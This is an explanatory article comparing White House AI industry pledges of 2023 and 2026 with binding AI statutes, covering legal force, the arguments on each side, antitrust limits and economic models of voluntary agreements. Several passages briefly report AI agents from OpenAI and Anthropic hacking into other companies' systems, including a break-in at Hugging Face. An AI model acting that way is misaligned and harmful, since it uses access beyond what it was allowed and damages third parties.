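# White House Industry Pledges and Statutes as Tools for Governing AI

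## What White House pledges and statutes are

A White House pledge is a public promise that companies make at the request of the president or the president's staff, without any law requiring it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it covers until the legislature amends or repeals it, a court strikes it down or a higher law overrides it. Both have been used to govern artificial intelligence in the United States since 2023. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump, whose AI policies otherwise differ sharply, each brought large AI companies to the White House to make public promises. Over the same years, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed binding AI laws, while Congress passed no general law on the safety of the most advanced systems.

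Most of these efforts concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each statute sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers. A signatory is a company that has signed a pledge.

### Making a pledge

The White House usually begins the process of securing a pledge by inviting companies to meet. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris invited the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting, and a second meeting, on cybersecurity, followed at the companies' request. On 21 July Biden convened seven companies to announce their commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for that day, lists eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. By then,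 officials had also consulted twenty foreign governments about the text.

The idea for the September 2026 pledge came instead from a company chief, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and circulated a draft. Huang gathered support among the other guests, and he and administration officials helped shape the wording. The executives agreed on the text over lunch at the White House on 29 September, about a week after the dinner.

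An accord that a company chief drafted is a borderline case, but it meets the definition above because the president hosted the lunch, his officials worked on the text beforehand, and he signed and published the accord himself.

The signing event is a large part of the point of a White House pledge. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that after the lunch Trump walked the executives out to the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour while they stood in a row behind him. That night he posted the one-page text on his own social network. It sets out four layers of control: internal checks on what a model can do and how it behaves, a team to make sure those checks work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Accounts differ on the name. Stan calls it the "White House Accord on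 Super Intelligence", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The White House more often publishes a pledge as a fact sheet, which is a press document. Its March 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, summarises in four bullet points what seven companies promised about electricity for their data centres, then gives a longer list of the president's other energy policies.

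The people involved decide what happens after the event. Members of a White House task force met the signatories of the 2026 accord on 3 December and agreed the first dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The wording on the board committee is softer. The White House says the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

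### Why a pledge binds no one by itself

The 2026 accord is, as Trump put it, "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law, so a president's signature on a company's promise creates no legal duty. A pledge is not normally a contract either, because the government gives the companies nothing definite in exchange and the text provides no remedy if they fall short. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement of the 2026 accord, and DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* found no terms on enforcement or compliance in the 2023 commitments.

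A signatory can therefore drop a pledge without breaking any law that the pledge created, but it may still break another law. The DWT lawyers pointed to deception authority, the power of the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general to act against a company whose public statements mislead consumers. That power comes from statute and would apply to the same statement if the company had made it without White House involvement.

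### The other tools

Presidents, agencies and legislatures have four further tools, all of which can carry legal force.

| Tool | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge | Companies, at the request of the president or staff | No one, in law | Any signatory, for itself |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies and officials; companies only where a statute allows it | The same or a later president; the courts; Congress, within limits |
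| Proclamation | The president | Often no one; the public, where a statute gives it effect | The same or a later president, in most cases; the courts; Congress |
| Agency rule | A federal agency, using power that Congress gave it | Everyone the rule covers | The agency, by making a new rule; the courts; Congress |
| Statute | A legislature, usually with the president's or governor's signature | Everyone it covers | The legislature; the courts; for a state law, also Congress |

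An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, so it seldom applies to private companies directly. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, comes close to a pledge because it requires agencies to run a federal review of unreleased frontier models but lets companies choose whether to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) explains that companies may submit a model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and that the order rules out any mandatory licence.

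A proclamation is a formal public announcement by the president, addressed mostly to people outside the government. Many are ceremonial and declare a day or week in honour of something. Others have major consequences because statutes passed by Congress give them the legal force to change a tariff, close the border to a class of travellers or protect an area of federal land.

An agency rule, or regulation, fills in the details of a statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, take public comments, and give reasons for the final text. It must follow the same steps to withdraw a rule, and issuing or withdrawing one commonly takes a year or more. Anyone harmed by a final rule can ask a court to set it aside, for instance because the agency exceeded its powers or reasoned badly.

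A federal statute needs a majority in both the House and the Senate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. State laws follow a similar path through a legislature and a governor. In the European Union, the Parliament and the member states' governments adopt laws together, and a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state. A statute binds companies whether or not they supported it. It also binds the executive. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from fourteen state attorneys general, notes in discussing civil rights law that a president cannot rewrite an act of Congress by executive order, and an agency cannot do so by rule or memorandum. A president can still reduce a statute's effect by enforcing it weakly, but it remains law for the next president to enforce.

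Codification means turning the content of a pledge into binding law. Both AI safety pledges allow for it. The companies' 2023 commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord includes a statement that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps". In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) interpreted this as leaving open the possibility of regulation.

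Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also deliberately displace all state rules in a field. The White House (2026) proposed preempting state AI laws in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which remains a proposal. A pledge cannot preempt state law, so California's law applies to a company that has signed the 2026 accord just as it did before the company signed.

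### Why a president may prefer a pledge

The most obvious reason to use a pledge is that it needs no vote. Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse, and Johnson, whose chamber would have to pass a bill, told reporters that consensus had been "elusive". Trump also did not want a bill. Rugaber and colleagues reported that on the day of the signing he promised the government would not limit AI development. But OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and elections were five weeks away. A pledge let him respond without regulating. Biden, by contrast, said in 2023 that he would pursue legislation as well. Pledges appealed to him because they could be in place sooner. The DWT lawyers expected binding requirements to be slow in coming and thought the commitments would provide "some measure of accountability"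 in the meantime.

A pledge also avoids rulemaking, so no agency has to publish a draft, answer comments or show that Congress gave it the power to act. A pledge can therefore cover things that the president has no authority to order. For example, state regulators set most household electricity rates, and the president cannot dictate them. He can, however, ask technology companies to promise to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and seven companies made that promise in March 2026.

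A company that objects to a rule can sue the agency, but a company that objects to a pledge can decline to sign it. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both the 2023 commitments and the electricity pledge. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, came to the lunch in September 2026, but neither company signed the accord. Because pledges are voluntary, courts have nothing to strike down or enforce, and companies that don't sign have no obligations under them.

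### The AI pledges and the main AI laws

The pledges:

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight commitments on safety, security and trust (the 2023 commitments); other companies join later.
- March 2026: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need (the Ratepayer Protection Pledge).
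- September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, agree to internal controls and outside audits (the 2026 accord).

The statutes:

- European Union: the AI Act, in force since August 2024, with powers for the European Commission to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.
- California: the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since January 2026.
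- New York: the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois: SB 315, signed in July 2026, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires outside audits from 2028.

### Five questions for comparing them

Much of the disagreement between supporters of pledges and supporters of statutes depends on five questions on which there is evidence.

1. How precise is the wording? Until December 2026 the accord contained no dates, so nobody could have shown that a signatory was late. An observer can now check on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. As Stan points out, though, no date exists by which the auditors must finish their work.

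2. Do companies comply? Counting kept promises is not enough to answer this. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps, or had promised them before. To credit a pledge with good conduct that would have happened anyway is a selection effect, and it can make a pledge look more effective than it was.

3. Who can enforce it? A statute normally names an enforcer and a penalty. Behind a pledge stand the press, customers and the president's displeasure, together with whatever older laws happen to apply. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA; Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

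4. What outlasts a president? A new president can rescind a predecessor's executive orders, and Trump did this to earlier orders on AI oversight. A pledge is odder. The promise belongs to the companies, so a new president cannot revoke it, but can stop asking whether they have kept it.

5. What happens to legislation? A pledge might serve as the first draft of a law. It might also weaken the legislative threat, meaning the chance, as companies see it, that a binding law will pass if they do not act voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists raised the same doubt about Executive Order 14409: whether it was a foundation for statutes or something the administration meant to leave standing in their place.

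## The arguments for pledges and for statute

Few people in the debate over White House pledges oppose all legislation, and most supporters of statute accept pledges in the meantime. They disagree about how much an unenforceable pledge achieves and how much harm a hasty law would do. The 2026 accord brought out most of the arguments at once, because the president, the Speaker of the House and the companies had to defend a pledge while some senators wanted a bill.

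### The case for pledges

Supporters of pledges argue first that pledges are faster than statutes. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), Speaker of the House Mike Johnson recalled that a House task force spent most of 2024 on a set of principles, and that a Senate group published 31 pages of its own that May. He said much of this work was now "obsolete" because the leading labs had moved so far ahead. Because those documents were never laws, their ageing shows how slowly Congress moves, but not how well a statute would have worked. The European Union's AI Act is a closer test. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models before the Act came into force in August 2024.

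Passing a statute is often only the first step, because an agency must then write the detailed rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI develops on a different timescale from federal rulemaking. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a similar argument for the Biden administration's commitments, saying that officials and companies can create and refine "soft law" (norms that no court enforces) much faster than legislation. The executives signed the 2026 accord about a week after the state dinner that led to it, although Johnson said he had been urging such a meeting for weeks. They then took two months to agree on the first deadlines, which Stan reported in December.

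The second argument is that developers know what their models can do before anyone else does, and they employ many of the people able to test them. According to Duball, Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The accord weakens this claim, since every signatory agreed to let an outside auditor assess its controls. A narrower version of the argument still holds, because a legislature writing technical requirements without the developers' help would probably get some of them wrong.

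Mistakes matter more in a statute because they are harder to undo. A company can change what it tests for within days of discovering a new danger, while a legislature has to pass another bill or leave the details to an agency. Juan Londoño, who analyses technology policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has warned against rigid rules that could "smother" a technology before people understand its benefits. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". But he was proposing an industry standards body, which could be adaptable without being a pledge. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. A company can also weaken a pledge as quickly as it can strengthen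 one.

A less familiar argument for pledges is that they may avoid legal challenges that would delay a statute. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, pointed out that a law forcing companies to open their data and models to outsiders might violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a federal court struck down a Maryland law that required online platforms to publish information about the political advertisements they carried. A company that discloses the same information voluntarily cannot bring such a challenge. Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore expected the 2023 commitments to produce more transparency in the short run than a mandate held up in court. The companies' testing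 would also generate records that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use as evidence. Nonnecke conceded that companies have a financial incentive to design evaluations that make their products look good.

Trump's own case relied more on trust and rivalry with China than on mechanisms. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". In his account, the race with China will have only one winner, so any rule that slows American companies harms the country. Johnson added a reason to expect compliance: the executives were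 willing to "put their names on the line". A broken promise would embarrass a chief executive who signed it in person beside the president more than it would embarrass an anonymous compliance department, but the effect depends on whether anyone finds out.

### What the signatories said

The executives made more modest claims for the accord than Trump did. Zuckerberg told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start. Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", and said developers would have to create safety technology alongside new capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the most guarded. He said that AI has "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion", which suggests he thought the agreement he had just signed was incomplete.

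Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the signing to the company's president, Greg Brockman, but gave a television interview the same day. Rugaber and colleagues quote him as saying that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Because no statute required the halt, it is evidence for the voluntary approach. Duball, however, relays evidence against that approach from a *New York Times* report the same week. According to the report, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company ignored staff concerns about security and executives pressed for faster testing.

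Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had already asked for federal law. Each published a framework for governing frontier AI in June 2026, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Signing a pledge therefore does not mean that these companies oppose a statute. They differ on what a good statute would contain, and a pledge does not commit them to any of those ideas.

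### Cato's qualified approval

The Cato Institute's view of the accord is mixed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" because it sets out a path towards a standard that the industry would apply to itself, but added that other questions in frontier AI governance remain unanswered.

Londoño's other writing that autumn covers two problems that no voluntary accord can settle. One is the growing number of differing state laws. Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, as long as it is a single statute that preempts the states' rules. Only Congress can pass such a law, so on this point a libertarian critic of regulation needs legislation as much as the accord's opponents do.

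The other problem is the government's own conduct. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that federal power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected speech. Pledges are therefore not clearly the gentler tool, because a company may sign a "voluntary" promise out of fear of what officials could do to it under other powers. A statute limits officials as well as companies, whereas a company that signs a pledge under such pressure has no rule to cite and no decision to appeal.

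The Cato Institute is also concerned about secrecy. In its August 2026 press notice *Cato’s Londoño*, Londoño says that a voluntary, unpublished framework for testing AI would reassure nobody. The accord is more open, at least in its text, which Trump published the day he signed it.

### The case for statute

A law covers companies that would never sign a pledge, which matters most if the careless developers are the ones that refuse to sign. *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, accepts that most frontier labs are responsible and cooperate with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models before release when companies volunteer them. It still concludes that voluntary review is "not a durable solution", and proposes barring the public release of any model that fails a mandatory review. But it acknowledges that CAISI's $15 million budget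 is too small for this work. A legal duty to submit models would achieve little if the government lacked the staff to examine them.

Another argument for statute is that it can set penalties. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, asked on the day of the signing whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of their shares instead. The question applies even to honest executives, because a board has to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the consequences of skipping it, and where no law sets a fine, only reputation and conscience favour the measure. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) identifies an earlier problem,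 which is that the companies remain free to decide how broad and deep their own oversight will be.

Academic critics said much the same about the 2023 commitments. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* that there were "no teeth here". Bender suspected that the wording was vague because it reflected what the companies would accept, and argued that the government should "act in the public interest and regulate" rather than compromise with companies. The commitments also addressed models that use other software tools or copy themselves, a concern Bender dismissed as part of the hype about AI. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have since made the worry about tools look better founded.

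The same article quotes Nonnecke as a sceptic, only days before the essay calling the commitments a game changer. Nonnecke told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". The two positions are compatible, because Nonnecke thought the commitments were weak compared with European law but possibly the strongest measure available in a country whose legislature was stuck. Much of the praise for pledges likewise depends on legislative deadlock, so it is less convincing wherever a legislature proves able to act.

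Statutes can also let people outside a company act against it. A regulator needs legal power to demand documents or impose a fine, and an injured person needs a legal claim before a court will hear the case. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said that the only way to reduce AI's harms to Americans was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". Pascal argues that developers make unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences.

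Existing law lets some people sue. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies on a California statute against unauthorised access to computers. But nobody yet knows how well such laws fit harm caused by an autonomous agent, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it faced "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer's pledge to behave well does not change the rules on liability, but a statute could. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would use one to settle much of the uncertainty. It proposes strict liability for the most advanced systems, so that an injured person would not have to prove the developer was careless. For somewhat less capable systems, courts would presume negligence unless the developer showed otherwise.

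In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure". A decade ago, Khan said, social media companies also claimed that old laws did not fit their new products and offered to police themselves, and "innumerable harms" followed. This is a judgement on the industry's whole record, so it cannot show how a specific written commitment would perform. Khan drew a more exact comparison with railways, medicines and nuclear power, which were also transformative and dangerous and for which Congress passed laws. Under a federal law of 1938, for example, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, so no manufacturer could beat its rivals to market by skipping the tests.

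### Competition and the careful company

The drug law illustrates the economic argument for statute, which applies even when every company acts in good faith. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each could spend two more months testing before release. If both test, neither falls behind, but if only one tests, the other has the market to itself for two months. Each company therefore gains by releasing early, whatever it expects its rival to do, even though both might prefer that both test. A statute that requires every developer to run the tests removes the advantage of skipping them.

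An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes competition among the labs in these terms and calls the result a race to the bottom on safety. It cites a series of resignations by frontier lab staff worried about safety. However, the example above leaves out that customers may avoid a developer whose products cause harm, in which case careful testing pays for itself. Customers are more likely to do so when the harm falls on them than when it falls on somebody else, as at Hugging Face.

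In principle, a pledge could solve the same problem if every serious competitor signed it and each could see that the others were complying. The industry has built part of what this would require. Within days of the announcement of the 2023 commitments, four of the seven original signatories formed the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group, which Nonnecke counted as an early success. According to Lawfare, every major frontier lab except Musk's xAI now belongs to it, but membership is voluntary and the forum has no statutory authority or government oversight. It therefore has no rule it could enforce against a member that released a model early.

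### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If the companies tried to make their restraint binding on one another, they would risk violating antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between rivals to limit output, and often condemn them without considering the reasons behind them. A pact between frontier developers to train smaller models, or to release them later, would look much like such an agreement. Companies can be fined up to $100 million, individuals can be imprisoned, and injured customers or competitors can sue for three times their losses.

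Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the premise that competition itself was the danger and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. A president's approval does not provide much protection either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had acted together to raise petrol prices pointed out that federal officials had known of the scheme. The Court held that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised.

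The president cannot make a joint slowdown lawful by signing a pledge. The 2026 accord carries less antitrust risk because it makes "every company" responsible for "its own technology", with its own controls and auditor. If the companies took up Trump's suggestion that they police each other and began punishing a rival for releasing too soon, they would move closer to conduct that antitrust law forbids.

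Congress could remove the risk in two ways. It could impose the limit itself, in which case public officials would choose the pace of development and each company would obey the law without needing an agreement with the others. Or it could pass an antitrust exemption that allowed the companies to negotiate a limit among themselves, which would leave the choice of pace to them.

In September 2026, Amodei appealed for an intentional slowdown and asked for an antitrust exemption, saying that competitors needed permission to coordinate. He said that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. A week later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said regulations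 could become "barriers to entry" that protect established companies from challengers, and an exemption would then let those companies stop competing with one another. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and presented this as a personal opinion. The administration's position later hardened, judging by the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson's warning applies most strongly to the combination he described, in which a handful of companies could both shape the rules and agree on the pace. Those companies would have a cartel's powers, whatever their motives. The warning applies less to a limit that Congress sets for everyone, although compliance costs would still burden a small newcomer more than Google. The American state laws address part of that concern by placing their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

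The companies may also need less help than they say. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that antitrust law already leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. The Justice Department, for example, will tell companies on request whether it would challenge a plan, and a federal statute reduces the damages that registered joint research ventures can face. These options suit shared research and common testing standards, but they give much less reassurance to rivals who want to agree not to release a model before a certain date.

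### The facts in dispute

Part of this quarrel is about principle. Bender would object to the government bargaining with companies over public safety even if the companies kept every promise, and no evidence about compliance would change that. But both sides also make claims that could turn out to be wrong:

- **Companies keep promises that nobody can enforce.** Trump says they are already policing themselves. Khan and Schatz expect commercial pressure to win. Any test has to guard against the selection effect.
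- **The technology outruns any law.** Johnson's obsolete principles support this. It is more plausible for detailed technical limits than for a duty to report serious incidents, which does not depend on how a model works.
- **Outsiders cannot judge frontier models well.** Trump said so on the day he signed an accord that relies on outside auditors. Third Way believes a federal body could do it with enough money.
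- **Competition punishes the careful.** Lawfare's analysis and Pascal's criticism both depend on this, while Huang sees no conflict between safety and innovation.
- **Existing law can reach a broken promise.** Nonnecke counted on the FTC. Khan doubts that the agency will act independently while Trump is president, and advised taking its current investigation of AI companies "with a huge grain of salt".
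- **A pledge brings legislation closer.** Zuckerberg called the accord a start, but on the afternoon of the signing Johnson promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

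## Pledges as a step before law

Some supporters of pledges see them as temporary trials for a law. Companies try out a set of duties, officials learn which ones work, and a legislature then makes those binding. The Biden White House took roughly this position in 2023, with commitments that were to lapse once regulations replaced them. According to Stan, Zuckerberg called the 2026 accord a start and something "that the whole industry could come to", which leaves open whether the next step is a law or another pledge. The administration's plans are also unclear. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, while Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

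Testing a duty through a pledge before making it law has practical advantages. A law that requires outside audits works only if competent auditors exist, and the accord gives six companies a reason to hire some before the Illinois audit requirement begins in 2028. Legislators can see what a duty costs before they impose it on everyone. Companies that have already paid for a safeguard may also want their rivals to be required to pay for it. But legislators learn from a trial only if they see the results, and under the accord the reports go to each company's own board committee.

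The main objection is that a company may sign because it expects the pledge to make a law less likely. Economists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly in connection with pollution.

### Bargaining under a legislative threat

In environmental economics, a voluntary agreement is a promise that a polluter makes to a regulator, often to avoid a law. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) treats the chance of that law as fixed and examines what a company would agree to. Its companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), reports that with a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. How much the company cuts pollution under the agreement depends on how likely the law is. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can achieve the pollution cut that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

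A simple case shows why. Suppose a law would require a company to make an effort S, measured in units of safety work, at a cost of S²/2. Because the cost rises with the square of the effort, each unit costs more than the one before. The law passes with probability p, so a company that waits has an expected cost of p × S²/2. If the company instead promises a smaller effort V, and signing ends the threat, it pays V²/2 for certain. It will accept any promise that costs no more than waiting:

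V²/2 ≤ p × S²/2, and therefore V ≤ S√p.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, use a more general form of the same condition.

Suppose the law would require S = 10 units of work and has a probability p = 0.36 of passing. Complying with it would cost the company 50, so the expected cost of waiting is 18. A pledge of 6 units also costs 18, so 6 is the most the company will accept. If the government waits for the law instead, it has a 36 per cent chance of getting 10 units, an average of 3.6. The pledge therefore yields 2.4 more units than waiting, at no extra expected cost to the company. This is possible because the last few units are the most expensive, and the company will do many cheaper ones to avoid the risk of having to do them.

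All of this assumes that the company keeps its promise. If it carries out only a share k of a pledge of 6, the public gets 6k units, which is more than the average of 3.6 from waiting for the law only when k is above 0.6. A company that kept half of the pledge would do three units of real safety work, and observers might well praise it, but the public would have done better on average by waiting. The record of the 2023 commitments offers a rough guide to the value of k.

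If the law has only a 4 per cent chance of passing, the company's expected cost of waiting falls to 2, so it will promise at most 2 units. Waiting yields 0.4 on average, so the pledge is better as long as the company keeps more than a fifth of it.

| Chance that the law passes (p) | Most the company will promise | Average effort from waiting | Share of the pledge it must keep to beat waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
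| 0.04 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.36 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.81 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

The share in the last column is always √p. When Congress is deadlocked, a pledge easily does better than waiting, but companies have little reason to promise much. They will promise a lot when a law is close to passing, but the government then gives up a lot by accepting, so even modest backsliding makes it a bad deal. A fully kept pledge has its largest advantage over waiting, 2.5 units, when the chance of a law is one in four.

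These calculations treat every unit of effort as equally valuable, which may be wrong for AI safety. If a developer's security keeps intruders out only when it is complete, a 36 per cent chance of 10 units could be worth more than a guaranteed 6.

### When the assumptions fail

The example rests on three assumptions that are each doubtful for AI: that companies fully obey the law if it passes, that the government wins the best terms available, and that signing ends the threat of legislation.

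Companies do not always obey laws, so suppose they would do only half of what this one required. Waiting would then yield 1.8 units on average, and a pledge of 6 units would do better than waiting if a company kept more than 30 per cent of it. However, a company that expected lax enforcement would have less to fear from the law and would promise at most 3 units, which raises the necessary share back to 60 per cent. Weak enforcement of statutes therefore strengthens the case for pledges only if companies overestimate how strictly officials will enforce them.

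The government may also get poor terms. The company in the example would accept up to 6, but a government that cared only about average effort would gain from anything above 3.6. Fleckinger and Glachant say the outcome within such a range depends on the two sides' bargaining power. If the two sides settled on 4, the company would have to keep more than 90 per cent of its promise for the government to do better than it would by waiting. If a company chief drafts the text, as Zuckerberg did in 2026, the terms are more likely to fall near the bottom of the range than the top.

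A government that does not want a law might accept even less than 3.6, and then the pledge would be worse than waiting, even if the company kept it fully. Hansen (1997) studied a regulator whose interests differ from the legislature's and warned that such agreements can reduce social welfare. In Hansen's analysis, giving the legislature an effective veto reduced this danger but did not remove it. Congress has no vote on a White House pledge, and Trump opposed limits on AI development.

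A president also cannot promise that no law will follow. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a regulator who makes an agreement commits not to adopt further policies, but a White House pledge does not bind Congress or the states to do the same. Suppose that signing cuts the chance of the law from 0.36 to 0.2 instead of to zero, and that work done under the pledge counts towards the law's requirements. The company still risks having to meet the full 10 units, so it will promise only about 4.5. The public still gets more than it would by waiting, an average of about 5.6 units from the pledge and the possible law together. If signing had no effect on the chance of the law, the company would promise nothing that cost it money.

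In the theory, companies make costly promises to avoid a law, whereas supporters of the third view see pledges as a first step and hope that a law will follow. The two are compatible if the law copies the pledge. A company that intended to do 6 units loses little when Congress requires 6, and it gains if its rivals must now do the same. It wanted to avoid a law requiring 10. If a signatory fights codification of its own promises, people may therefore suspect that it meant to do less than it said, although it might also fear fines for honest mistakes or want to keep the freedom to change its methods.

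### Signing to buy time

Almost no voluntary agreement is legally binding, so Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops the assumption in most models that companies keep their agreements. If a company breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature and ask for the law that the agreement had put off. That takes time, and a company generally cares less about a future cost than a present one. In Glachant's model, a polluter is therefore willing to sign any agreement, however demanding, since it can gain from the delay without intending to comply.

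In the example, breaking a pledge of 6 units saves the company 18 now but revives the threat of a law, which has an expected cost of 18 later. If the company gives later costs half the weight of present ones, the threat counts for only 9, and the company will keep a pledge only up to about 4.2 units. A frontier developer that thinks a two-month lead could decide the market probably gives even less weight to a law that may be years away.

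Corporate lobbying weakens the law that Congress would pass, which makes a pledge look better by comparison. But that weaker law is also the punishment for breaking the pledge, so companies have less reason to comply. Glachant's later paper, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, finds that unenforceable agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the company nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. Patience matters because it gives a company reason to comply even when the law would arrive late.

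### Companies that do not sign

When a pledge removes the threat of a law, it removes it for the whole industry, so a company that refuses to sign benefits without committing to anything. Economists call this free riding. Suppose the signatories in the first example make up three quarters of the industry. Even if they keep a pledge of 6 in full, the average effort across the industry is 4.5, and they must keep at least 80 per cent of the pledge to match waiting for a law that covers everyone. If they make up less than 60 per cent of the industry, the pledge achieves less than waiting for the law, even if they keep it in full.

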